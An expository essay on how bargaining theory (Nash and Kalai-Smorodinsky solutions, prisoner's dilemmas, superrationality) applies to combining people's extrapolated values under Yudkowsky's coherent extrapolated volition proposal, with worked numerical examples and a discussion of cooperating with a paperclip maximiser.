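# Bargaining between conflicting moral systems when extrapolated values are combined

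## Extrapolated values, aggregation and bargaining

People disagree about what is right and what is worth having, and part of that disagreement comes from ignorance or haste. Some proposals for deciding on behalf of many people therefore combine idealised values, meaning what each person would want with more knowledge and more time to think. The best known is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for a superintelligent AI. Combining idealised values is trivial if they all agree. Otherwise, whoever combines them must decide how much of one person's aims to give up for another's, and the result may amount to a bargain between moral systems.

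A moral system here is a set of values that ranks possible worlds. It can be a party to a bargain, as a person, a species or a civilisation can. Saying that a moral system "wants" or "accepts" something means that someone acting on it alone would want or accept that thing. Economists have had exact tools for studying bargains since 1950, and most of them also apply to moral systems, though sometimes awkwardly.

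### What a person would want

Yudkowsky introduces extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A follows Fred's words without helping him, since Fred asked for box A only because he believed it held the diamond. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and his wish for box B his volition. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew what he does not know now.

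Extrapolating a person's values is easy when they are only missing a fact. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that his real motive is hatred of Steve, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This takes more than correcting a belief, because the extrapolator must judge which part of Fred to side with.

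The further a person's values are extrapolated, the less of the result that person may recognise. Yudkowsky describes the "distance" of an extrapolation as short if the person would agree with the result as soon as someone explained it, and long if their present self would find it incomprehensible. He imagines asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, and slightly different circumstances during that teaching would probably lead him to write a different AI. Extrapolating even one person's volition may therefore give no single answer.

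### Disagreements that survive

Suppose a woman and a man disagree about whether to dam a river. She opposes the dam because she thinks it will flood a village. If a survey shows that nobody lives in the valley and she drops her objection, their values never differed, and extrapolation resolves the disagreement without a concession from either side. But after they both read the survey, she may still prefer a wild river to cheap electricity, while he prefers the electricity. More facts will not resolve that disagreement, and only disagreements of this kind can call for a bargain.

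Nobody knows how much disagreement is of that sort, since nobody has carried out the extrapolation. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, allows that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about other things. Under CEV, the AI would act mainly where the extrapolated wishes agree. *Convergence and Compromise*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes two routes by which humanity might deliberately reach a very good future. In the first, people converge widely on the right moral view and are motivated to promote it. In the second, they converge only in part and make up the difference through trade or compromise. Forethought considers the second more likely. If that is right, the terms of the compromise matter a great deal, and stating them requires a way to measure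 what each party gets.

### Utilities without a common scale

The usual measure is a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash used a version John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a few years earlier, in which the numbers also reflect choices between gambles.

In a simple example, two moral systems, A and B, must share a fixed stock of resources. A gets a fraction x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. A's utility is x, so it values every unit equally. B's utility is √(1 − x), so each additional unit does B less good than the one before. A quarter of the stock gives B a utility of √0.25 = 0.5, halfway between its utility from nothing and its utility from the whole stock. B is therefore indifferent between a quarter for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing, while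 A would need at least half for certain to give up the same toss.

Choices like these determine B's utility function except for its zero and its unit. Nash notes that if u describes a party's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. No choice B could make would show whether the whole stock is worth 1, 2 or 1,000 to it, and the same is true of A. Their preferences therefore don't determine which of them cares more.

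This causes a problem for anyone who wants to add the utilities. The sum x + √(1 − x) is largest when A gets three quarters of the stock. Doubling all of B's numbers doesn't change B's preferences, but the sum becomes x + 2√(1 − x), which is largest when B gets everything. Adding utilities therefore requires first choosing a rule for setting the scales, called normalisation, which bargaining theory tries to do without.

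### Pareto-optimal outcomes and the baseline

Pareto optimality rules out some outcomes without comparing the parties' scales. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. A split that leaves a tenth of the stock unused is not Pareto-optimal, because either party could have had that tenth without taking anything from the other. Every split that uses the whole stock is Pareto-optimal, including the one in which A takes everything, so the criterion doesn't settle how to divide the stock.

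A bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements and a baseline, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Economists call this baseline the disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any party can bring about the baseline on its own by refusing. So no party has reason to accept less than its baseline, and it makes sense to judge a deal by how much each party gains over it.

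Conflicting moral systems usually have something to gain from bargaining. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect more from a compromise than from fighting for everything. For example, if the two systems above are equally likely to win a fight, it is worth 0.5 to each. An agreement that gives A 60 per cent of the stock is worth 0.6 to A and about 0.63 to B.

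The baseline is harder to pin down for moral systems than for traders. Nash assumed that neither bargainer can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Two people trading goods come close to meeting this assumption, because each keeps what he brought if the talks fail. But a moral system ranks whole worlds, so what one party does with its own resources may be good or bad by the other's standards. If the parties are extrapolated values in a calculation, no actual talks take place, so whoever sets up the calculation has to stipulate what failure would have meant. It could be the world as it stands, a fight, or a lottery whose winner decides everything (a random-dictator baseline).

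### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the baseline:

(a − a₀) × (b − b₀)

Here a and b are the utilities that A and B get from the agreement, and a₀ and b₀ are their utilities at the baseline. An outcome is eligible only if a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀.

Nash did not start from the product. He set down conditions that a solution ought to meet and proved that only this one meets them all. The modern statements in Kıbrıs's survey and in Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, come to the following:

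- The outcome is Pareto-optimal.
- If the parties' situations are interchangeable, they get the same (symmetry).
- A change in the zero or the unit of a party's utility function makes no difference to the outcome (scale invariance).
- If some options disappear but the agreed outcome is still available, it remains the agreed outcome (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Rasmusen observes that the first two conditions are enough to produce an even split when two parties with identical utility functions divide a pie. The other conditions are meant for asymmetric cases.

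The proof starts with the outcome that has the largest product of gains over the baseline. Scale invariance lets us set the zeros and units of utility so that the baseline gives both parties 0 and this outcome gives both 1. No available outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because otherwise some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1, and (1, 1) was chosen as the outcome with the largest product. The set of options can therefore be enlarged to a symmetric one that still contains nothing with a total above 2. In this larger set, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave (1, 1) as the only candidate. By the last condition, (1, 1) remains the answer when the extra options are removed.

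In Nash's example, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. They value the goods differently and have no money. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack everything except the box, and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 units by his own valuations, and Jack gains 5 by his. These gains can't be compared to decide who got the better deal, because the units are arbitrary. If all of Jack's figures were multiplied by ten, the rule would produce the same swap.

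Kıbrıs notes that a rule like this can be read as a prediction of what rational bargainers would settle on, which is how Nash offered his, or as a recommendation of the kind an arbitrator might make. Anyone who combines extrapolated values needs the second reading, under which some of the conditions are less obvious. Nash justified symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. Applied to moral systems, symmetry means that two systems deserve equal weight regardless of how many people hold them or how plausible they are. A weighted version of the rule avoids this by giving each party's gain an exponent that represents its bargaining power, but someone has to choose the weights.

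The last condition is disputed even among economists. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up worse off when new options appear and the other party's best possible result stays the same. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose the baseline is zero for both parties and the options are (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0), (0, 1) and lotteries among them. Nash's rule gives each party 0.75. If an option worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B is then added, Nash's rule selects it, because the product of the gains is 0.7, compared with 0.56 before. B is now worse off, even though no option was removed and A's best possible result was already 1. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In this example, each party gets 0.75 before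 the option is added and about 0.77 afterwards, through a lottery.

### Two systems and one stock of resources

Suppose first that A and B both get nothing without an agreement. Nash's rule then maximises x√(1 − x). The same x maximises the square, x²(1 − x), whose slope, 2x − 3x², is zero at x = 2/3. So A gets two thirds of the stock and B gets one third, which is worth about 0.58 to B. Kıbrıs uses the same two utility functions for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, and also finds 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 0.62 to the party with linear utility.

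A does better because B has more to fear from failure. B values its first resources so highly that it would rather accept a modest certain share than risk losing everything, and under either rule a party gains when its opponent is more averse to risk. This is believable as a forecast of haggling but rather odd as a way of treating moral systems, since B loses out for being easy to satisfy. It also rewards pretence, since B's share would rise from a third to a half if it could pass off its values as linear. An AI that worked from a complete readout of people's minds, a possibility Yudkowsky mentions, would presumably be harder to fool than a negotiator.

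If only the baseline changes, the shares change too. Suppose B would get a utility of 0.5 without an agreement because it would keep a quarter of the stock, while A would keep nothing. Only the part of B's utility above 0.5 then counts, so the quantity to maximise is x(√(1 − x) − 0.5). If s is B's utility, A's share is 1 − s² and the product becomes (1 − s²)(s − 0.5). This is largest where 3s² − s − 1 = 0, which gives s ≈ 0.77 and lowers A's share to about 0.41.

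| B's utility at the baseline | A's share, Nash | B's utility, Nash | A's share, Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

A's baseline is zero in every row, and neither system's values change. A party that is content with the baseline has a stronger bargaining position, because it loses little by refusing. The opponent of the dam has this advantage if no agreement means no dam. Across these rows, the baseline matters much more than the choice of rule. Raising B's baseline from 0 to 0.5 reduces A's share of the stock by some 26 percentage points under Nash's rule. The two rules differ by only about five points when B's baseline is zero, and hardly differ by the third row.

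### The prisoner's dilemma

Writers on conflicts of values also use the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. In the usual story, a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) adds a friendlier version about caps. One person has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, the other has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would most like to have two caps. Each decides separately whether to give the cap away or keep it. If each person's own cap is worth 1 to them, the other's cap 2, and the pair 3, the payoffs are as shown below, with the row player's first in each cell.

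| | Column player gives | Column player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Row player gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row player keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player gives, the row player gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If the column player keeps, the row player gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is better either way, and the column player can reason identically, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had given. Any game has this structure if each player ranks the four results in this order, from best to worst: defecting alone, joint cooperation, joint defection, cooperating alone. The players must also be unable to make a binding agreement, since otherwise they would contract to swap.

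The players in the cap game know what they should agree on but have difficulty keeping to it. A and B, with their stock of resources, have difficulty choosing an agreement, because both prefer endless possible splits to the baseline but rank those splits in opposite orders. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) criticises international relations scholars for conflating the two problems and treating the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of bargaining. He argues that states negotiating a treaty nearly always face a bargaining problem first, over which treaty to have, and then something like a prisoner's dilemma over whether to honour it. Conditions that make a treaty easier to enforce can also make it harder to agree on. If states expect to deal with one another for a long time, they lose more by cheating, but they also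 lose more by accepting poor terms, so they may hold out longer before agreeing.

A single AI acting for everyone could solve the problem of enforcement by carrying out the combined plan itself, provided that no party could undo it. It would still have to choose among the possible plans. Parties that control their own resources and cannot be held to their promises must both agree on a plan and rely on each other to follow it. A formula for dividing the gains is of little use to them until each has some reason to expect the others to cooperate.

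## The 2004 proposal to act only where extrapolated wishes agree

An AI that carries out one plan for everyone needs a way to choose that plan when people disagree. Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI should mostly avoid choosing. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), it acts on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means that the extrapolation includes the effect people would have on one another. Where their wishes would still conflict, the AI leaves the matter open. If this works, nobody has to give anything up and there is nothing to bargain over, but a lot depends on how much agreement the AI needs before it acts.

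### How to measure coherence

Yudkowsky looks for "coherence", which he defines as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are clear and predictable on the point in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence rises as more people actively agree, and as their wishes rest on stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though confused opposition counts for less.

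A wish also counts for less the greater its spread, muddle or distance. Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that a person has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Distance is the gap between a person and an extrapolated version of him, such as between Fred the hunter-gatherer and a Fred who could design an AI. Yudkowsky describes all three quantities as ad hoc and expected to replace them.

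Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent. He gives no formula. If we multiply the number of people by the strength of their preference, the minority prevails when each of its members cares more than six times as much as each member of the majority. Someone would have to choose a common scale to make that comparison. Yudkowsky's two signs of strength can also conflict. A man furious about his neighbour's hedge may have stronger feelings than a philosopher who calmly concluded, after forty years of thought, that killing animals is wrong.

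Arbital applies the same idea to animals, arguing that vegans would not need to seize control of CEV to protect them. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Arbital explains this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a party can use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. This is a kind of bargaining, and the argument depends on it because the original rule did not specify how to weigh the strength of an objection against the number of people on each side.

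### Why blocking needs less agreement than steering

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Under his rule, the more of the range of possible futures an action closes off, the more agreement it needs. Suppose there are 100 equally large groups of possible futures. Avoiding one group closes off only that group, while steering into it closes off the other 99, so steering into it requires more agreement.

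Spread, muddle and distance also weaken a positive wish faster than they weaken a warning. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He doubts that this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but thinks it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI must leave the problem pending rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

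This caution seems sensible when wrongly blocking a change merely delays something good, but it is harder to defend when people die during the delay. If a little opposition is enough to block a change, a small group that sincerely believes death is good for people could keep everyone mortal. If blocking takes a lot of opposition, 99 per cent of people could do as they liked to the other 1 per cent. Weighting wishes by strength helps the 1 per cent, who would object very strongly, but it doesn't solve the first problem, because the believers in death may feel just as strongly. More knowledge might change their minds, but the rule has to work even if it doesn't.

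### Why Yudkowsky demoted the rules

Yudkowsky had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the paper, but kept both in the final version. He explains that he had confused two purposes. The first was to describe an "initial dynamic", the procedure the AI starts with, whose main task is to find out what procedure people would want in its place. The second was to describe a pleasant world to live in under settled rules. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence served the second purpose. They might still appear in the initial procedure, but only if they didn't make that procedure too hard to change.

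Yudkowsky worried that the programmers' original procedure would be too hard to replace. Even if a large majority of extrapolated people wanted a much better one, they might get only "something resembling a political compromise" between the two. He came to think that a new procedure with strong enough support should replace the old one entirely. Compromise, he argues, is itself a meta-rule, a rule about how to make rules, and people can hardly get rid of it if they have to compromise on how to do so. A club that can change its rules only by unanimous vote has the same problem, since one member who likes unanimity can preserve it. Yudkowsky accepted compromise over the ordinary rules people live under, but he objected to programmers building it into the method for choosing methods, because later generations might be unable to remove it.

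However, a decisive majority that can rewrite everything could also take a step that nobody can reverse, such as changing the list of people who count. Yudkowsky concedes that a selfish 80 per cent might disenfranchise a kinder 20 per cent. Requiring compromise would give the minority some protection, but it would also create the inertia he wanted to avoid. He also never says how strong a "sufficiently strong" win must be. Part of the original text supports reading CEV as a compromise between everyone's values, but Yudkowsky's revision contradicts that reading.

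Arbital suggests why people who would reject a compromise might still accept a shared procedure. Suppose two scientists disagree about the mass of an electron, with one believing it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither would want an AI programmed to believe 9.1 × 10⁻³¹, since both think that figure is false, but they could agree to let the AI work out the answer from the evidence. Arbital expresses hope that people with different moral views could agree on CEV for the same reason. The comparison works as long as there is a common question to answer. If two people's values would still differ after full extrapolation, which Arbital says is likely for some people, no evidence will show that one of them was wrong. A compromise between their values may then be less absurd than one between two estimates of an electron's mass.

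### Why the procedure starts with everyone together

Yudkowsky thinks the AI should start by combining people's wishes, though someone who distrusts majorities might prefer that it extrapolate each person separately and give each of them what they want. He thinks the separate approach might make sense as a final arrangement. But people extrapolated separately would have no way to redesign the rules that separate them, such as the rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other, so the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time. People extrapolated collectively could decide to hand power to individuals, but he sees no way to get from an individual procedure to a collective one. If only the reverse change were possible, he says, he would start with individuals.

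Infants are a hard case for the individual version. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old has no idea of growing into an adult human; that idea comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated the infant alone might turn it into something very strange, and nobody else's wishes would count unless the infant's extrapolated volition gave them weight. Under a collective procedure, other people's wishes can affect the outcome, and those people could later decide to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Yudkowsky includes all living humans at the start, much as he would want al-Qaeda programmers to include people unlike themselves.

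Separate individuals could set up a collective arrangement by contract, but a contract binds only those who sign it. One person among billions could hold out for the old rules, and infants cannot sign at all. The moral objection, that CEV could coerce people, is harder to answer. When a libertarian reader raised it, Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion. He defends the design as a precaution, arguing that extrapolated humanity could still choose libertarianism. This does little to reassure someone whose extrapolated values remain libertarian while most other people's do not. Yudkowsky says he might himself turn out to be in such a minority, of perhaps 5 per cent.

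### What happens when wishes fail to cohere

Yudkowsky insists that the procedure must not force agreement, because humanity may, in the relevant sense, want nothing. He would let the AI try only a few variations, such as extrapolating further or changing the order in which it considers questions, and would have a person check that the answer makes sense. Otherwise the AI could go through hundreds of definitions of "want" until one happened to produce agreement.

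Arbital distinguishes disagreement on particular questions from a general failure to find agreement. If people agree that they don't want a paperclip-making AI to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from destruction and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If the procedure cannot find even a shared wish to survive, the designers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating volition and should think again. This is reasonable advice for finding errors, but it partly determines in advance which results the procedure can produce. Arbital also warns about repeated attempts. If a project needed a dozen tries, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

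A single person's preferences can be incoherent too. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits those preferences. Arbital points out that a helper still has sensible options, such as offering all three at once, or letting the person choose and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

In Arbital's juice example, two people want juice but the helper can bring only one kind, which makes the case closer to a conflict between moral systems. The helper should look for a kind they both like. If there is none, it should look for a kind that one person likes and the other is indifferent to, and "flip a coin or something" to decide who wins. The AI therefore acts even though the two people want different things.

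The order of these steps matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ann gets 10 units of utility from orange juice and none from apple, while Ben gets 10 from apple and none from orange. Both get 4 from pear, and having no juice is worth 0 to each. Pear is the only juice they both like, so Arbital's advice is to bring pear. But both would prefer a coin toss between orange and apple, which is worth an average of 5 to each. If pear were worth 6 to each, both would prefer pear. Nash's rule, with no juice as the baseline, picks the option they both prefer in each case. It multiplies their utilities, which gives 25 for the coin toss, compared with 16 for pear in the first case and 36 in the second.

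### Doing nothing when resources are contested

An AI can leave pizza toppings alone because each person can eat a different pizza, but many moral wishes can't be satisfied separately like this. A commenter on Arbital's page observes that people have preferences about the world as well as about their own lives, and that these are almost bound to conflict because fulfilling any of them takes resources. The commenter also imagines becoming dictator of the world and trying to be fair, either by dividing all resources equally among living people or by doing nothing. People could justifiably object to both options.

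Suppose there are 100 uninhabited valleys. Followers of one moral system want them all left wild, followers of the other want them all farmed, and both wishes remain strong and clear after extrapolation. The wishes do not cohere, so the AI does not act. If nobody can reach the valleys without its help, they stay wild, and the first group gets everything it wanted. If people can reach them, the outcome depends on which group has more resources. Inaction is not neutral in either case. The original rule also favors the first group, because it requires more agreement to bring about a particular use of the valleys than to prevent one.

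Bargaining doesn't remove this bias if the baseline, meaning what happens without an agreement, is also inaction. Suppose each system's utility is the square root of the fraction of the valleys used as it wishes. With all the valleys wild, the first system already has the highest possible utility, 1. It has nothing to gain from an agreement about the valleys, so Nash's rule leaves them all wild. If the baseline is instead a coin toss that gives the winner all 100 valleys, each system expects a utility of 0.5. An even split gives both about 0.71, so Nash's rule gives each of them 50 valleys. The two systems want the same things in both cases, so the designer's choice of baseline determines whether the second system gets 50 valleys or none.

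Yudkowsky's account of what CEV is for offers a reply to this. He guesses that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid, not decide their future. Rough estimates might be good enough for that. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition, and he thinks this could be enough to write the procedure that replaces CEV. An AI that only prevented disasters would have much less to divide. But eventually someone will either farm the valleys or be kept out of them, and the replacement procedure will have to deal with the same disagreement.

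### Whether extrapolated values would converge

The problem would be small if extrapolation left few such disagreements. Yudkowsky expects it to remove many of them, because people often disagree as a result of factual mistakes, bad solutions to problems, or impulses they would rather not have. He also thinks goodwill adds up in a way that hatred does not. Two nations that hate each other want opposite things, while Gandhi and Martin Luther King both love everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. But two people can love everyone and still disagree about what would be good for others, as missionaries of rival religions do.

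In 2008 Yudkowsky explained further how people can be wrong about their own values. In his example, Bob says abortion is wrong, and Sally says it isn't. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can perceive, he may have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness, or his religious upbringing may still sway his judgement although he no longer considers it a valid influence. Bob's view on abortion is therefore only his best guess at what his values imply, and so is Sally's. If their underlying values are similar enough, at least one of them is mistaken and could in principle find out. Yudkowsky accepts that their values might differ at the root, but he thinks we should be very slow to say so of another human being.

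An evolutionary argument partly supports him. Yudkowsky explains in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) that complex adaptations involve many genes that work together. If gene B is useful only alongside gene A, selection cannot favour B much until nearly everyone has A. So almost all humans should share the complex parts of the human mind. This gives extrapolation a shared starting point but doesn't guarantee agreement, because similar desires can themselves cause conflict, as when two hungry people want the same loaf.

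The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more sceptical in their 2025 essay for Forethought. They accept that people with very different outlooks value health, wealth and autonomy, and that some moral disputes are really about facts. But health is useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about it may not last once people can pursue their final aims directly. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases today. With far more advanced technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which hardly any preferences remain, and the second would see little value in that.

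Some present agreement also comes from pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The spread of liberal values over the past few centuries doesn't prove much either. People with modern values naturally approve of a trend towards those values, and the trend might have been different if the industrial revolution had happened in China. Some past progress also happened because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which animals such as chickens cannot do.

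The paper compares moral reflection to a walk. People who start at the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. If people have so far done little reflecting, their present agreement is weak evidence that they would still agree after much more. This is a serious problem for CEV, which deliberately extends their reflection. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up further together may help, because they would influence one another as they reflect. But social influence includes the pressure to conform, so the designers would have to decide which kinds of influence to allow.

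The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes Sextus Empiricus, who inferred in antiquity that nothing is good or bad by nature, since people disagree about what is. Forethought doubts that convergence is likely, whether or not he was right. If there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, people who reflect well are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth might seem so alien that they would not want to act on it. If what is right for each person depends on what they would want after reflection, people are more likely to be motivated to act on it, but less likely to agree.

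In the second case, the difficulty is what Forethought calls "free parameters", details that reflection could settle in many different ways. Two people might both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which experiences are best or which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They might also disagree about how to reflect, for example how much weight to give intuition relative to simplicity. Forethought sees no reason to expect people with different starting points to settle all these details the same way.

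Not all of this counts against CEV. Forethought asks whether powerful people would both find the right values and act on them. Under CEV, the AI does the reflecting and the acting, so it matters less if people are too lazy or selfish to do either. The free parameters remain a problem, but mainly for steering the future. Utilitarians who cannot agree on the best possible experience can still agree that a universe of paperclips would be terrible. It is therefore reasonable to expect extrapolated people to agree on which disasters to prevent, but much less so to expect agreement on how to use everything that is left. For that, Forethought has more hope in moral trade, though only modest hope. It reports that MacAskill, after considering the arguments about both convergence and trade, puts the expected value of the future at 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be, assuming that humanity survives.

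## Cooperating with an agent that wants only paperclips

Moral trade works only if each side does its part, and people are most tempted to cheat when the other side's aims seem worthless to them. Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008) describes an extreme case in which humanity faces an agent that cares only about paperclips. He wrote it because he thought the usual story about two prisoners was fake.

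### Why he replaced the prisoners

In the version he criticises, two criminals each face a year in prison. Either can testify against the other, which takes a year off his own sentence and adds two years to his partner's. A selfish prisoner therefore testifies.

Few people are that selfish. Since testifying adds two years to the confederate's sentence, a prisoner who minds those years more than half as much as his own would rather stay silent. If both prisoners feel this way, there is no dilemma. Yudkowsky argues that people can't switch off sympathy and fairness on request, any more than a jury can forget how events turned out. They instinctively look for ways to get both prisoners to stay silent, whereas in the formal game each would prefer to betray a silent partner.

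One commenter, who evidently taught game theory, objected that the numbers in a payoff table already reflect everything a player cares about, including sympathy. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the usual story doesn't convey this because its payoffs are in years or dollars. He wanted a story whose stated payoffs were what the players cared about.

In his replacement, four billion people have a fatal disease that only substance S can cure. People can produce S only by working with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension, which can use S to make paperclips. Just before the link between the dimensions collapses, each side gets one chance to seize more S, which destroys some of it. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will afterwards. The maximiser cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so people can't influence it by offering to make paperclips here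 or threatening to destroy them.

| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

These payoffs are the same as in the cap game, with lives and paperclips in place of caps. Defecting saves an extra billion people whatever the maximiser does. Sympathy gives no reason to cooperate, because the maximiser feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no hurt at betrayal. Yudkowsky chose the figures to provoke indignation at trading a billion lives for two paperclips, so that defecting would seem right even against a maximiser that cooperated. But if both sides defect, a billion people die who would have lived if both had cooperated, and the maximiser also gets fewer paperclips.

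The maximiser has no reason to share human indignation, because by its values humanity is proposing to waste material that could be made into paperclips. The game would also stay the same if its payoffs were in trillions of paperclips.

Human moral systems rarely differ from each other as much as they differ from the goals of an agent that wants only paperclips. Two people who disagree about damming a river probably both care whether anyone starves, and a shared concern like that weakens the temptation to defect. But moral conviction can also strengthen that temptation. Someone who would happily serve an extra year in prison for a friend may feel he has no right to sacrifice other people's lives to be fair to an opponent, so he would defect for their sake with a clear conscience.

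Yudkowsky ends the post by asking readers who pride themselves on cooperating what they would do now. Some commenters said they would defect. Yudkowsky replied only that he had never said he would defect.

### Cooperating because the other player thinks alike

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperating with strangers, an idea he called superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) restates his argument as a donation game. Hofstadter writes to twenty people, who must answer C or D without consulting one another. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. They all care only about their own bank balance, and Hofstadter tells them he chose them because they think alike about odd problems like this one. If all twenty answer D, they get $5 each. If all twenty answer C, they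 get 19 × $2 = $38 each. A lone defector would get $43.

D pays $5 more than C whatever the others do, so under standard game theory a participant should choose D. Oesterheld recommends C, because people who think alike will probably reach the same answer, so a participant who chooses C should expect more Cs from the rest. The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If choosing C rather than D raises the probability that each of the others chooses C, the expected gain from them is $38 times that increase, which exceeds the $5 forgone once the increase is above about 0.13.

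Cooperating in the paperclip dilemma requires a much stronger correlation between the two agents' choices. Let p be the probability that the maximiser cooperates if humanity does, and q the probability that it cooperates if humanity defects. Cooperating saves 2p billion people on average and defecting saves 1 + 2q billion, so cooperating is better only if p exceeds q by more than 0.5.

Agents with different goals can still cooperate superrationally. Oesterheld distinguishes an agent's values from the way it decides how to pursue them, and superrationality requires similarity only in how agents decide. A paperclip maximiser that had thought about such dilemmas much as people do might decide in nearly the same way. But humanity has little reason to believe it is facing a maximiser like that, because it has never dealt with the maximiser before and people would be deciding while feeling fear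 and anger that the maximiser doesn't share.

A causal decision theorist would reject the inference however similar the players were, because on that view only an act's effects matter. Humanity's choice can't affect the maximiser's, so defecting saves an extra billion people either way, even if cooperating would be evidence that the maximiser will cooperate too. Similarly, visiting the doctor is evidence of illness, but staying at home doesn't make anyone well. An evidential decision theorist, who does count such evidence, can reply that a patient already knows his symptoms and learns nothing more about his health from deciding to make an appointment. A participant in Hofstadter's game, however, has little evidence about what the others will do besides his own choice.

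Oesterheld argues the point with a case of twenty exact copies of one person in identical surroundings. They will all answer C or all answer D, so if they follow the causal theorist's advice, they earn $5 each instead of $38. The causal theorist can agree that copies who cooperate end up richer and still insist that each of them passed up $5. Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, and a party to a moral bargain may not know which view its opponent holds.

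### Readable dispositions and enforceable agreements

The causal theorist has less to object to if agents decide in advance what kind of agent to be and others can see their decision. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational people with no concern for one another would become "constrained maximisers". A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair and beneficial joint plan, even when she could gain by breaking it, if she expects to do better by keeping to it than if everyone acted separately. She looks after her own interests when she expects the other person to cheat.

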